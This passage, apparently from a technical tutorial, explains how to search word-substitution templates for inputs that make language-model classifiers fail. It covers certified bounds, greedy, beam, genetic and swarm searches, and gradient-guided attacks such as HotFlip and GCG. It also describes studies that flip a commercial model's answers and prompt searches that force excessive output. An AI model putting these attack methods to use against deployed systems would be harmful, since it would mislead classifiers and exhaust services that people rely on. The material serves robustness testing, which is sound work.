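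The stretched region also loosens the bound when many slots may change. Suppose one slot of the running template can lower a first-layer unit by 1 and each of the other nine can lower it by 0.1. The largest possible drop is 1.9, but a corner stretched tenfold gives a drop of 10. Huang and colleagues wanted to allow only a few substitutions, so they rejected a plain box around the word vectors, which would let every word change at once. In a template where every slot may change, it is better to find the worst token in each slot separately and add the effects, which gives the exact limit of 1.9 for a single weighted sum.

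### What these certificates have achieved

Huang and colleagues found that the bounds were very loose on ordinary classifiers, so they trained classifiers to have tight bounds. Their training loss combined the usual error with the error computed from the worst-case logits, and the weight on the worst-case error rose gradually from 0 to 0.75. The table compares these classifiers with ordinary ones. Its last two columns give the share of test sentences that passed the exhaustive check.

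| Experiment | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, interval training | All variants correct, ordinary training | All variants correct, interval training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, up to 3 typos | 79.8% | 74.2% | 10.3% | 73.1% |
| SST, up to 3 synonyms | 84.8% | 81.7% | 69.8% | 76.5% |
| AG News, up to 2 typos | 89.5% | 87.6% | 65.1% | 87.1% |

The training greatly improved robustness to typos but lowered accuracy on unaltered text by 1.9 to 5.6 points. For the SST typo classifier, interval propagation alone could certify about as many sentences as enumeration, with orders of magnitude fewer forward passes.

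Training a model to be easy to verify is of limited use to someone testing a finished language model, who can't retrain it. Huang and colleagues tightened the bounds somewhat by using word vectors that place synonyms close together, which raised the share of certified sentences by up to 33.2% for an ordinary classifier and one substitution. But their networks had only a few layers, all convolutional or fully connected, and the researchers expected the bounds to loosen in deeper networks.

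More recent certified training has mostly refined the bounds for similarly modest architectures. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, bound how fast each output can change as the word vectors change, and train the network to keep those bounds small. They report a certified accuracy of 84.3% on IMDB film reviews, about 16.7% above interval propagation. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, also bound the curvature and report 90.7% on a Yahoo dataset. The 2025 method covers convolutional networks, LSTMs (an older recurrent design) and S4, a state space model. The 2026 method covers only the first two, and neither method covers transformers. Bouri and Saoud object in both papers that certified defences often assume the attacker's synonym lists are known. This is a fair objection to defences, but it doesn't apply to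 a template, because the tester wrote its lists.

Most verifiers for transformers carry intervals, linear bounds or related shapes through the network one operation at a time. According to *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026), none of them guarantees how close its bound is to the true worst case, so a certificate may fail because the model is fragile or because the method is weak.

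Ataei's own results concern a single attention head, the component with which a transformer combines information from different positions. For listed substitutions, the exact worst case turns out to be easy to compute. Fix the token at the position from which the head reads. Every position *j* then has a score *s*ⱼ, which sets its weight, and a value *h*ⱼ, which is what it contributes to the chosen output direction. The head's output is the weighted average

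Σ *e*^(*s*ⱼ) *h*ⱼ / Σ *e*^(*s*ⱼ).

This weighted average exceeds a number λ exactly when Σ *e*^(*s*ⱼ)(*h*ⱼ − λ) is positive. Each term depends on the token at only one position, so we can choose the token that maximizes each slot's term separately, then check the sign of the sum. Repeating this for different values of λ closes in on the maximum. If the head reads from a fixed word at the end of the running template, covering all 9,765,625 inputs takes 50 scores for the slot tokens and one for each fixed word. If the head reads from a slot, we repeat the calculation for each token that slot can hold.

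A huge number of combinations doesn't by itself make a problem hard. Enclosing the tokens in boxes can make it harder. Ataei proves that finding the exact worst case over boxes is NP-hard (as hard as 3-SAT) for as few as two tokens if the reading position also varies. But the easy case, where the choices for each slot are independent, doesn't extend to a whole model, because after the first layer the vector at each position already mixes information from several slots.

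For that harder setting, Ataei developed an approximate certificate and tested it on every attention head of GPT-2 small, varying the vectors that each head reads. On every head, its bounds were tighter than those of CROWN, a standard method based on linear bounds, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. CROWN's bounds were looser largely because it maximises each operation separately, the same problem as with *u* and *v* in the small network above. These certificates cover only parts of a small 2019 model, which is still far from certifying a current language model on a template.

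### Shorter proofs from knowing the mechanism

Knowing what a particular model does can replace some of the enumeration. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* on 151 transformers small enough to check in full. The models had one layer with one attention head and were trained from different random starting points. Each received four numbers between 0 and 63 and had to output the largest. This is a template with four slots, 64 possible tokens in each and no fixed words, which gives 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs.

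The models had learned a simple method in which the head gives larger numbers more weight, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies the number it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

Gross and colleagues used this description to prove lower bounds on a model's accuracy. The brute-force proof runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs. A shorter proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It is called cubic because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. For the input 17, 40, 5, 23, the simplified sequences include 17, 40, 17, 23 and 5, 40, 5, 23. Because attention computes a weighted average, a model that is right on all the simplified versions of a sequence must be right on the sequence itself. There are at most 64³ = 262,144 choices of the three numbers, and the proof assumes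 the worst possible order for each.

Even shorter proofs group together all the numbers well below the largest and use the worst case for the whole group. Some also replace the attention calculation with a simpler approximation and a bound on its error.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proven (mean of 151 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
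| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Quadratic, two versions | 2²¹ | 31.6% and 28.3% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force and loses less than five percentage points. The next reduction in computation, by a factor of 16, loses another 25 points.

The averaging step in the table reduces a common source of looseness in bounds. Suppose the quantity to be bounded is *f*(*x*, *y*) + *g*(*y*, *z*). Minimising the two parts separately takes little compute, but the bound can be loose because *y* can take different values in each. If *g* depends mostly on *y*, averaging *g* over *z* and moving that average into the first part leaves a small remainder in the second. The minimum of the first part then accounts for most of the effect of *y*. This step doubled the accuracy that the sub-cubic proof could guarantee. The researchers knew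 where to apply it because they understood which parts of the model varied with which tokens.

The cubic proof guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.31%, but it leaves about 787,000 inputs uncovered, so it can't establish whether a model ever fails. On average, the models fail on about 13,000 inputs. The proof also identifies which sequences it covers, so a tester could run the model on only the others and find its exact accuracy with about a twentieth of the runs needed for full enumeration.

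It is unclear how far this approach can go beyond toy models. The models tested had only attention layers, and their task has a short, exact description, which sentiment does not. Worst-case errors also accumulate. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix in the attention calculation separately, each error was small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice. Without one, a proof has to assume that they do, and deeper models have more layers over which the assumed error can grow.

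## Greedy, beam, local and population search using only the model's outputs

When a template is too large to enumerate and no proof covers the model, the tester can use the output probabilities from earlier assignments to choose later ones. These searches can miss a failure, but they need few queries, about 50 for the simplest one on the running template.

### Changing one slot at a time

Most of these searches start from an original input, such as the running sentence with the words printed in its brackets. The versions that Yoo and colleagues compared change each slot at most once.

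Greedy search with word-importance ranking makes a single pass through the slots.

1. Delete the word in each slot in turn, or replace it with a placeholder, and record how much the score changes. This takes 10 queries.
2. Rank the slots by the size of that change.
3. Try the four other tokens in the top-ranked slot and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Do the same in the next slot, with the earlier choices in place, until the model fails or no slots are left.

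Steps 3 and 4 take at most 10 × 4 = 40 queries, for a total of 50. The counts here and below exclude the one query for the original. Deleting a word can break the sentence, as in "the quiet office in, and I was delighted", so the queries in step 1 are used only to order the slots. A tester with the model's weights can order the slots by gradients instead.

Full greedy search has no fixed order. At each step it tries every other token in every unchanged slot and keeps the single best change. The first step takes 40 queries, the second 36, and so on, for a total of

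4 × (10 + 9 + … + 1) = 220.

The extra queries remeasure each slot's effect after every change, so the search can adjust if changing the city makes the colour matter more.

In Yoo and colleagues' pseudocode, both searches take the best substitute even if it lowers the score. A tester can instead keep the current token when every substitute is worse. With either rule, the program should record the best assignment found so far.

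### A decoy, and a wider beam

For example, a template might have two slots. Slot A can hold any one of three tokens, numbered 0 to 2, and slot B can hold either of two, numbered 0 and 1. The original input is (0, 0), and the model fails when the score exceeds 0.5.

| | B = 0 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A = 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| A = 2 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

Greedy search tries the three single-slot changes, which score 0.25, 0.40 and 0.20, and sets A to 2. Only slot B is left, and changing it lowers the score to 0.35, so the search ends with a best score of 0.40. It never tries (1, 1), the only failure. Setting A to 2 is a decoy because it is the best first change but leads away from the failure. Setting A to 1 alone lowers the starting score by 0.05 and setting B to 1 alone lowers it by 0.10, but making both changes raises it by 0.50.

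Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several assignments at once. The number it keeps is the beam width, *b*.

1. Run every single-slot change of the original and keep the *b* with the highest scores.
2. Run every change of one more slot in each of those, and keep the best *b* of the new assignments.
3. Repeat until the model fails or every slot has changed.

With a width of 2, the first round keeps (2, 0) at 0.40 and (1, 0) at 0.25. The second round changes slot B in both, which gives 0.35 and 0.80. The beam finds the failure only because it kept (1, 0), which scored lower than the original. If the original, at 0.30, had also been a candidate, the beam would have kept it instead of (1, 0) and missed the failure.

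By then the beam has run all six assignments, so it saves nothing in such a small template, but it does save runs when there are more slots. On the running template, a beam of width 8 runs 40 assignments in the first round and at most 8 × 4 × (9 + 8 + … + 1) = 1,440 in the rest, for a total of at most 1,480. The total is usually lower because two paths can lead to the same assignment. For example, if the eight changes kept in the first round are all in different slots, 28 of the 288 second-round candidates are duplicates.

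A beam of width 8 can still follow decoys and miss a failure. Suppose "red" and "Rome" cause a failure only together, and each lowers the score on its own. If eight other single-slot changes score higher, the beam drops both words in the first round. A tester who suspects that a pair of words is responsible can run all 761 inputs within two changes of the original, using about half the beam's maximum number of queries. This finds any pair that causes a failure with the other eight slots unchanged.

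### When greedy search is exact

If the slots don't interact, each token adds a fixed amount to the score, whatever the other slots hold:

score(*a*) = *c* + *g*₁(*a*₁) + *g*₂(*a*₂) + … + *g*ₙ(*a*ₙ).

Greedy search then finds the highest score, as long as it can keep a slot's original token when that token is best. If only three slots may change, full greedy search still finds the highest score because it takes the three largest gains.

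Effects on a probability can't add up in this way without limit, since a probability can't exceed 1. But greedy search is still exact if there are two labels and the effects add up in the wrong label's logit minus the correct label's. The probability of the wrong label always rises with that difference, so the same assignment maximizes both.

In this case, the tester can use even fewer queries by running the 40 single-slot changes, combining the best token from each slot, and running the result, for a total of 41. The tester can also compare the measured logit difference with the sum of the separate effects. If they differ, some slots interact. In the two-slot example, adding the separate effects gives a predicted score of 0.30 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.15 for (1, 1), but the true score is 0.80. Agreement on one assignment doesn't rule out interactions in others.

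Interactions between slots can mislead greedy search only when the best token in one slot depends on the token in another. If "Rome" is the worst city for the model in every sentence, a search that tries the cities in any one sentence will pick it, even if it does more damage in some sentences than in others.

### Diminishing returns

A weaker condition than independence still gives a guarantee when only *m* slots may change. Let *f*(*S*) be the highest score that the search can reach by changing only the slots in the set *S*. The function is submodular if a slot adds less to a larger set than to a smaller one. In symbols, if *X* is contained in *Y* and slot *i* is in neither,

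*f*(*X* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*(*X*) ≥ *f*(*Y* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*(*Y*).

Under this condition, greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the highest score possible with *m* slots. Suppose that adding the best *m* slots would raise the current score by *G*. With diminishing returns, their separate gains add up to at least *G*, so at least one of them gains *G*/*m* or more on its own. The greedy choice gains at least as much, so each step leaves at most 1 − 1/*m* of the gap to the highest possible score. After *m* steps, at most (1 − 1/*m*)ᵐ of the initial gap remains, which is less than 1/*e*. With three slots, at most 8/27 remains, so greedy search achieves at least 70% of the possible improvement.

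However, a search can meet the 63% guarantee without finding a failure. If the best reachable score is 0.75, the guaranteed score is only 0.47, below the threshold of 0.5. The guarantee also holds only if the search can compute *f*(*S*), the best score over all fillings of the chosen slots. Checking every filling of five slots takes 5⁵ = 3,125 queries. An ordinary greedy search keeps the tokens it has already chosen instead, so it may fall short of *f*(*S*).

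*Discrete Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* proves that *f* is submodular for two kinds of network:

- A convolutional classifier that reads the text in windows, without a softmax layer or dropout (randomly switching off units). The windows must not overlap, the output weights must not be negative, and no substitute may lower the response of any filter.
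- A recurrent network whose memory is a single number. Its recurrent and output weights must be positive, and its activation function must be non-decreasing and concave (rising ever more slowly).

These conditions are very strict, and the proofs don't cover either model used in the same paper's experiments, an LSTM with 512 hidden units and a convolutional network with dropout. In the recurrent case, the best token for a slot doesn't depend on the tokens in the other slots. Greedy search would therefore find the maximum anyway if every slot could change, so the guarantee matters only when *m* is small.

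Real models rarely meet the condition exactly. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, give a counterexample from BERT on film reviews. Substituting the word "get" raised the probability of the "negative" label by 2.9 millionths, but by 4.8 millionths if "cinema" had already been substituted elsewhere in the sentence. When they checked 300 texts from three datasets, the score was submodular for only one text. Even a tiny violation fails this test, so the result shows little about how badly greedy search does. It is compatible with Yoo and colleagues' suspicion, based on their own results, that the problem is approximately submodular for transformers.

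### Undoing earlier choices

Unlike a search that may change each slot only once, the local search of Liu and colleagues can correct an early mistake, because it can change a slot that still holds its original token, restore the original token, or exchange one substitute for another. On a template, these moves are the 40 single-slot changes to the current assignment.

1. Run all the single-slot changes of the current assignment.
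2. If the best one beats the current score, move there and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise stop.

The first round takes 40 queries. Each later round takes 36, because the program has already run the alternatives in the slot it just changed. A search that makes ten moves and then stops uses 40 + 10 × 36 = 400 queries. If each move must raise the score by at least 0.01, the search can make at most 100 moves and use at most 3,640 queries.

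Being able to go back doesn't solve the decoy example. From (2, 0), the possible moves lead to scores of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.35, all lower than the current 0.40, so the search stops there too. An assignment that no single-slot change improves is a local optimum. Starting elsewhere helps, since four of the six possible starting points lead to 0.80. A search for any failure can start from any assignment, but a search for a small change to a given sentence has fewer possible starting points.

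For submodular scores, Liu and colleagues conclude that local search stops at no less than half the highest possible score if some word has more than two substitutes. The running template meets this condition, with four substitutes per slot, but the proof has a gap. It treats an input as a set of substitutes and gives a score of 0 to any set with two substitutes for the same word. Suppose that "red", "white" and "green" can replace "blue". Adding "green" to the set {"red"} lowers its score to 0, while adding it to {"red", "white"} changes nothing, because that set already scores 0. Adding "green" to the larger set therefore lowers the score less, which is the opposite of diminishing returns. So the score can't be submodular in the case that the guarantee is meant to cover. A more general version of the bound subtracts a correction for departures from submodularity, but the correction can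 be large enough to leave no guarantee.

The experiments are better evidence for the method. Liu and colleagues took five published attacks, replaced only the search algorithm and ran both versions on 26 combinations of model and task. Local search succeeded on more texts in 25 of them. The table gives four of the comparisons, with the average number of queries per text. (SNLI consists of sentence pairs in which the model judges whether one follows from the other.)

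| Original search | Model and data | Original search | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm | BERT, short film reviews (SST-2) | 89.4%, 1,642 queries | 89.6%, 344 queries |
| Particle swarm | BERT, long film reviews (IMDB) | 94.8%, 5,375 queries | 94.2%, 4,332 queries |
| Genetic | small network, SNLI | 33.8%, 2,989 queries | 42.8%, 128 queries |
| Importance ranking | BERT, short film reviews (MR) | 78.6%, 128 queries | 92.9%, 614 queries |

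Liu and colleagues describe an order-of-magnitude reduction over swarm and genetic search in six of eight comparisons, but their figures show a reduction of more than ten times in two and between 1.2 and 9 times in the others. When they removed the restoring and exchanging moves from local search, leaving ordinary greedy search, success rates were consistently lower.

### Searching with a population

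Population methods keep many assignments and combine them. The genetic algorithm in the comparison by Yoo and colleagues has a population of 60 and runs for up to 20 generations.

1. Make each of the 60 members by picking a random slot of the original and trying its four substitutes, keeping the best.
2. Carry the highest-scoring member into the next generation unchanged.
3. Make each of the other 59 from two parents, drawn at random with a preference for high scores. The child takes some of its tokens from one parent and some from the other.
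4. Pick a random slot in the child, try its four substitutes and keep the best.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the model fails or the generations run out.

This takes at most 60 × 4 + 20 × 59 × 4 = 4,960 queries. Combining parents can join changes that arose separately, such as "red" in one parent and "Rome" in the other. If a child breaks one of the template's constraints, Yoo and colleagues' program tries again up to 20 times, then uses one of the parents instead.

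Each member of the first generation is the original with the best substitute in one slot, so the running template has at most ten different members, however large the population is. If "red" doesn't give the best score in its slot, no member contains it. A tester can avoid this by starting from 60 random assignments.

Particle swarm optimisation also has 60 members and runs for up to 20 rounds. In each round, it considers all 40 single-slot changes to each member and samples one. It then mixes the member with that member's best version so far and with the best assignment that any member has found. Because it considers every change for every member, it needs by far the most queries of these methods, up to 60 × 40 × 20 = 48,000.

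The next table compares the maximum costs for templates with five tokens per slot. The figures for local search assume as many moves as there are slots.

| Search | 10 slots | 20 slots |
|---|---|---|
| Importance ranking | 50 | 100 |
| Full greedy | 220 | 840 |
| Local search | 400 | 1,600 |
| Beam, width 8 | 1,480 | 6,160 |
| Genetic | 4,960 | 4,960 |
| Particle swarm | 48,000 | 96,000 |
| Enumeration | 9,765,625 | 95 trillion |

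At 1,000 queries a second, even the swarm search finishes the 20-slot template in under two minutes. With a small model and ten slots, a tester can run importance ranking, full greedy search, beam search and a check of all pairs in about 2,500 queries total, or two and a half seconds.

### What the 2020 benchmark found

Yoo and colleagues compared these methods, except local search, on BERT and an LSTM, using Yelp business reviews, shorter film reviews and SNLI. The three search spaces took their substitute words from GloVe word vectors, HowNet and WordNet respectively, and each comparison kept the search space fixed. The table shows the results for BERT with GloVe substitutes, with the number of queries averaged over successful attacks.

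| Search | Yelp: success | Yelp: queries | Film reviews: success | Film reviews: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slots in random order | 29.9% | 61 | 17.6% | 12 |
| Importance ranking | 33.2% | 187 | 17.8% | 28 |
| Full greedy | 39.5% | 810 | 20.6% | 35 |
| Beam, width 8 | 42.7% | 5,546 | 21.8% | 175 |
| Genetic | 37.6% | 5,098 | 21.8% | 516 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 | 21.8% | 2,413 |

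On the long Yelp reviews, searches that used more queries generally succeeded more often. The swarm search had a success rate of 47.2%, compared with 33.2% for importance ranking, but it used over 100 times as many queries. On the film reviews, the beam, genetic and swarm searches all reached 21.8%, although the swarm search used nearly 14 times as many queries as the beam search. Most templates are closer in length to the film reviews.

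Genetic search performed worst relative to the number of queries it used. It had a higher success rate than beam search in only one of 15 combinations of model, data and search space, and it used more queries in 11.

These averages leave out failed attacks, so they understate how much searching a tester should plan for. A failed search continues until it reaches its limit or has no changes left to try. The averages also make stronger methods look less efficient, because they include the harder texts on which only those methods succeed.

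Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and importance ranking for anything longer than a few sentences. If the number of queries doesn't matter, they recommend beam search or particle swarm search for longer texts as well. On both kinds of review, importance ranking did best with a small budget, but full greedy and beam search overtook it as the budget grew. On SNLI, ranking often wasn't worth the queries it used, because the sentences are so short that a greedy search could finish with few more queries than it took to rank the words.

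The later study by Zhan and colleagues suggests that search method matters less than search space. They ran eight published attacks on BERT in two standard spaces, a strict one that allowed only substitutes very close in meaning and a loose one without that limit. On news articles, TextFooler, which uses importance ranking, succeeded on 8.3% of texts in the strict space and 85.2% in the loose one. The swarm search succeeded on 25.6% and 94.0%, but in the loose space it needed 14,804 queries per success, compared with 314 for TextFooler. If a template yields no failures, adding words to its lists may therefore help more than using a more elaborate search, as long as the added words preserve the right label.

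### Black-box searches on newer models

Recent work uses much the same searches on models newer than BERT and LSTMs. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) attacks news and review classifiers that include versions of GPT-2, T5 and Llama 3. One of its procedures tries synonyms in order of similarity and stops at the first that makes the classifier fail. This is sensible when any failure will do, because it avoids testing the remaining synonyms.

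*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) uses beam search and can remove words as well as replace them. The paper argues that greedy search in order of word importance often changes more words than necessary. The benchmark by Yoo and colleagues supports this. In successful attacks on BERT with Yelp reviews and GloVe substitutes, greedy search with importance ranking changed 6.5% of the words, while beam search changed 3.2%.

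Two studies from 2026 test Jev, a commercial model from the company TypeSafe. Given a question about a document, Jev returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text, which is the feedback these searches need. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies twelve kinds of edit to questions that Jev had answered correctly. For changes of wording, it uses a greedy search over characters with up to 1,024 queries, importance ranking over synonyms with up to 256, and a beam search over paraphrases with up to 64.

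In a sample that covered all the kinds of edit, the first edit proposed flipped 13.1% of the answers, and searching raised this to 43.2%. However, the most effective edits added new text, such as a flawed argument for the wrong answer. Synonyms, paraphrases and reordered options flipped at most 9.1% of the answers. Failures in this model are therefore hard to find with a template of near-synonyms, even with a search.

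Jev's output also varies slightly between identical requests, and 0.17% of its correct answers flipped when Hu and colleagues asked again. This noise affects a search more than a single test, because a search picks the highest of many scores and so tends to favour assignments whose scores the noise happened to raise. Hu and colleagues kept searching until the answer was wrong by a margin of 0.1. A tester can also rerun the winning assignment several times before reporting it.

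The other study, *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026), used an evolutionary search without crossover. The search appends a short text to a document to try to make Jev deny the document's topic. The added text cannot contain words that name the topic, so the right answer stays the same. In each generation, the program makes 64 new texts from the best 16 by changing, moving, adding or removing one to three words, then keeps the best 16 of all the texts. A limit of 2,000 queries allows about 31 generations, which take about two minutes. The search flipped Jev's answer for 30% of the AG News articles tried, 55% of the 20 Newsgroups messages and 5% of the DBpedia entries. Without a search, the starting text flipped none of the answers.

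The same loop works on a template if each edit changes one to three slots. Changing several slots at once matters in the decoy example, where the failure is two changes away and either change alone lowers the score.

A search can score prompts using only the model's text output if the goal concerns the text itself. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) searches for short prompts that make a model write at great length. Each prompt has three to seven tokens, all of them English words, so the search space resembles a template with no fixed words. The paper's genetic search cuts two good prompts at a random point, joins the pieces and replaces some tokens at random. The table shows how often the output was at least twice as long as the model's context window, the amount of text the model is built to handle.

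| Model | Prompts from the search | Random prompts of 3 to 7 words |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 25.2% | 5.2% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 7.7% | 5.8% |

Manu and colleagues conclude that the search beat every baseline on all three models, but the figures show a clear advantage only on Phi-3. On DeepSeek-Coder, the random prompts produced slightly longer outputs on average than the search did. Without the random prompts, the search would have looked successful on all three models. Search results should therefore be reported alongside what random assignments achieve with the same number of queries.

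Another approach is to train a model to propose the changes. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, rewarding the attacker according to the target's responses, and reports that the target's accuracy on sentence pairs fell to 2% within 20 queries per input. However, the attacker first has to learn from the target. Manu and colleagues also trained such an attacker and found that it took substantially more computation than their genetic search because training required so many runs of the target model. Training may be worthwhile for someone testing thousands of templates on one model, but for a single ten-slot template, a beam search would probably finish before the training had got far.

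## Gradient-guided search when each slot allows few tokens

A searcher who has the model's weights can use one gradient to estimate the effect of every token swap in every slot, without running the model on each one. Computing that gradient takes about as much compute as three queries, even if each slot may hold any of 50,000 tokens. Many well-known prompt searches rely on this saving. The saving is much smaller when each slot allows few tokens. The running template, for example, has only 40 single-slot changes to test.

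### The estimate behind HotFlip

A model represents each token *v* by a vector *e*(*v*), its embedding. Suppose a slot holds token *a*, and let *g* be the gradient of the score with respect to the vector in that slot. Now slide that vector along a straight line from *e*(*a*) to the embedding of another token, *e*(*b*). At the start of the line, the score changes at the rate *g* · (*e*(*b*) − *e*(*a*)), where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. If the rate stayed the same along the whole line, the swap would change the score by

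change ≈ *g* · (*e*(*b*) − *e*(*a*)).

This first-order estimate uses the score's slope at the current token and ignores how that slope changes further away. One forward pass and one backward pass give the gradient *g* for every slot. Multiplying each *g* by the embedding table gives an estimate for every token in the vocabulary.

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used this estimate to attack a news classifier that reads text one character at a time. *HotFlip* represents each character as a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the character present and 0s elsewhere, so the estimate is the derivative for the new character minus the derivative for the old one.

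A gradient-guided beam search of width *b* that makes *r* changes needs about *b* × *r* forward passes and as many backward passes. Running the model on every possible change, instead of estimating the effects from gradients, would multiply the number of forward passes by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet. With a beam width of 10, the search changed 4.18% of the characters on average to mislead the classifier.

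The same method did much worse when Ebrahimi and colleagues restricted it to a few sensible substitutes. On film reviews, they replaced a word only with one that had a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and they never replaced stop words. The search then found one or two changes that made the classifier mislabel a sentence for only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had labeled correctly.

### A swap that the estimate ranks last

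A small example shows how the estimate can fail. Let the colour slot of the running template have embeddings (*x*, *y*) with two numbers each, and keep the other nine slots fixed. Let the score be the wrong label's logit minus the right label's, so that the model fails when it is above 0:

score = *x* − 0.5*y* + 3 max(0, *y* − 1) − 2.

The slot holds "blue", which has embedding (1, 0) and scores −1. Near that point *y* is below 1, so the ReLU unit is off and the gradient is (1, −0.5). The embedding of "red" differs from that of "blue" by (0.6, 0.2), so the estimated change in score from switching to "red" is 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.5.

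| New token | Embedding | Estimated change | True change | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| black | (1.4, −0.4) | +0.6 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| red | (1.6, 0.2) | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| white | (0.8, 0.4) | −0.4 | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| green | (1.2, 1.6) | −0.6 | +1.2 | +0.2 |

The estimate is exact for three of the four tokens, but it ranks "green", the only failure, last. "Green" switches on a ReLU unit that is off at "blue", so the gradient at "blue" doesn't include that unit's effect. A search that checked only the two best-ranked tokens would miss this failure, which querying all four would find.

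The estimated effect of changing several slots is also just the sum of the estimates for each slot, so it leaves out interactions like the one in the earlier decoy example. Computing a new gradient after each change, as HotFlip's beam search does, can reduce this problem, but the first change may still lead the search away from the failure.

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (*ADAPT*, 2025) tested how well the estimate predicts real improvements. They searched for short prompts that strongly activate a chosen latent in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. A latent is a direction in the model's activations that tends to respond to one kind of text. At many points in earlier searches, they drew tokens from the 1,024 with the best estimates and ran the model on them. Tokens near the bottom of this shortlist raised the activation almost as often as those near the top, but the largest gains came disproportionately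 from the top.

The estimate carries some information, despite the flat result within the shortlist of 1,024, which is already a small part of a large vocabulary. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens from the whole vocabulary instead, the better-ranked ones improved the score more often. But the estimate is a poor guide to which of a few tokens is best.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the estimate only to choose which token substitutions to test. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) gives GCG's original settings for a search over 20 free tokens, shown in brackets below.

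1. Run the model forward and backward on the current input to get the gradient in every slot.
2. In each slot, shortlist the tokens with the best estimates (256 per slot).
3. Make a batch of new inputs (512). For each one, copy the current input, pick a slot at random, and put in a random token from its shortlist.
4. Run the model on the whole batch.
5. Move to the input with the best score, and return to step 1 (500 times).

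The shortlists hold 20 × 256 = 5,120 swaps, so each batch tests at most a tenth of them. The random draw spreads the tests over all the slots, including those where every estimate is poor. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, also checks a shortlist with real forward passes, but only for one slot at a time.

To use GCG on a template, the program must mask the estimates before it makes the shortlists. In each slot, it sets the estimate to minus infinity for the current token and for every token outside the candidate set. It never picks a position that holds a fixed word. If a constraint links two slots, such as two names that must differ, the mask for one depends on the token in the other, so the program must update that mask after each move.

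Masking after step 2 would not work, because the 256 best tokens out of 50,000 would rarely include any of the four allowed ones. If the estimates were unrelated to which tokens are allowed, about one slot in fifty would keep an allowed token.

When an entry has several tokens and its replacement has the same number, the program can add the estimates for each position. If a name of three tokens replaces "Paris", every later token shifts position, and the simple formula no longer applies. Running the model on the new sentence avoids this problem.

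With the mask in place, the running template allows 40 swaps, so a batch of 512 would contain each about 13 times. After removing duplicates, the program tests every swap, so the gradient doesn't affect the result. GCG is then the local search described earlier, with an unnecessary backward pass in each round.

### Forty queries against one gradient

The cost comparison that follows is our own calculation, not a published result. It uses the convention in *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026), which counts 2*N* operations per token for a forward pass and 4*N* for a backward pass, where *N* is the number of parameters outside the embeddings. A gradient takes one of each, or 6*N*, so it costs as much as three queries. (The figure of 4*N* comes from training, where the backward pass also computes gradients for the weights. A search can skip those and pay about two queries, which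 changes little below.)

The table compares one step of each search. The last column describes a longer template with more tokens in each slot.

| | 10 slots, 5 tokens each | 10 slots, 50,000 tokens each | 200 slots, 50 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every single-slot change, exactly | 40 | 499,990 | 9,800 |
| Gradient alone | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Inputs checked from the shortlist | 10 | 512 | 512 |
| Gradient and checks | 13 | 515 | 515 |
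| Saving | 3-fold | 971-fold | 19-fold |

Testing all of the roughly half a million swaps over the full vocabulary takes more than eight minutes per step at 1,000 queries a second, so a gradient is indispensable. The running template has only 40 swaps, which take 0.04 seconds to test. Using the gradient there saves 27 queries but may drop the only swap that helps. This risk is smaller over the full vocabulary, where thousands of swaps may help and a step needs only one of them.

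A tester can avoid this risk by using the gradient only to order the tests. The search then takes the first swap that raises the score, and runs all 40 tests only if none does. If exactly one swap helps, a random order reaches it after 20.5 queries on average. Computing the gradient takes as much compute as 3 queries, so it helps only if it brings that average below 17.5. At best it saves 16.5 queries per step, and if no swap helps, the step takes the equivalent of 43 queries instead of 40.

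Gradients do not shorten the end of the search, because the program must still run all single-slot changes to confirm that none improves the assignment.

Models that read from left to right can reuse stored computation, which further narrows the gap between trying every swap and using a gradient. If the question about sentiment comes before the sentence, each swap requires new computation only from its own slot onwards. The 40 swaps then need 576 token computations instead of 2,000, equivalent to 11.5 full queries. The gradient can reuse the same stored beginning, which reduces its computation to about 1.3 queries, so its maximum saving drops from 37 queries per step to about 10. A graphics processor can also run 40 short inputs as one batch, whereas a gradient-guided search has to finish the backward pass before choosing which swaps to check.

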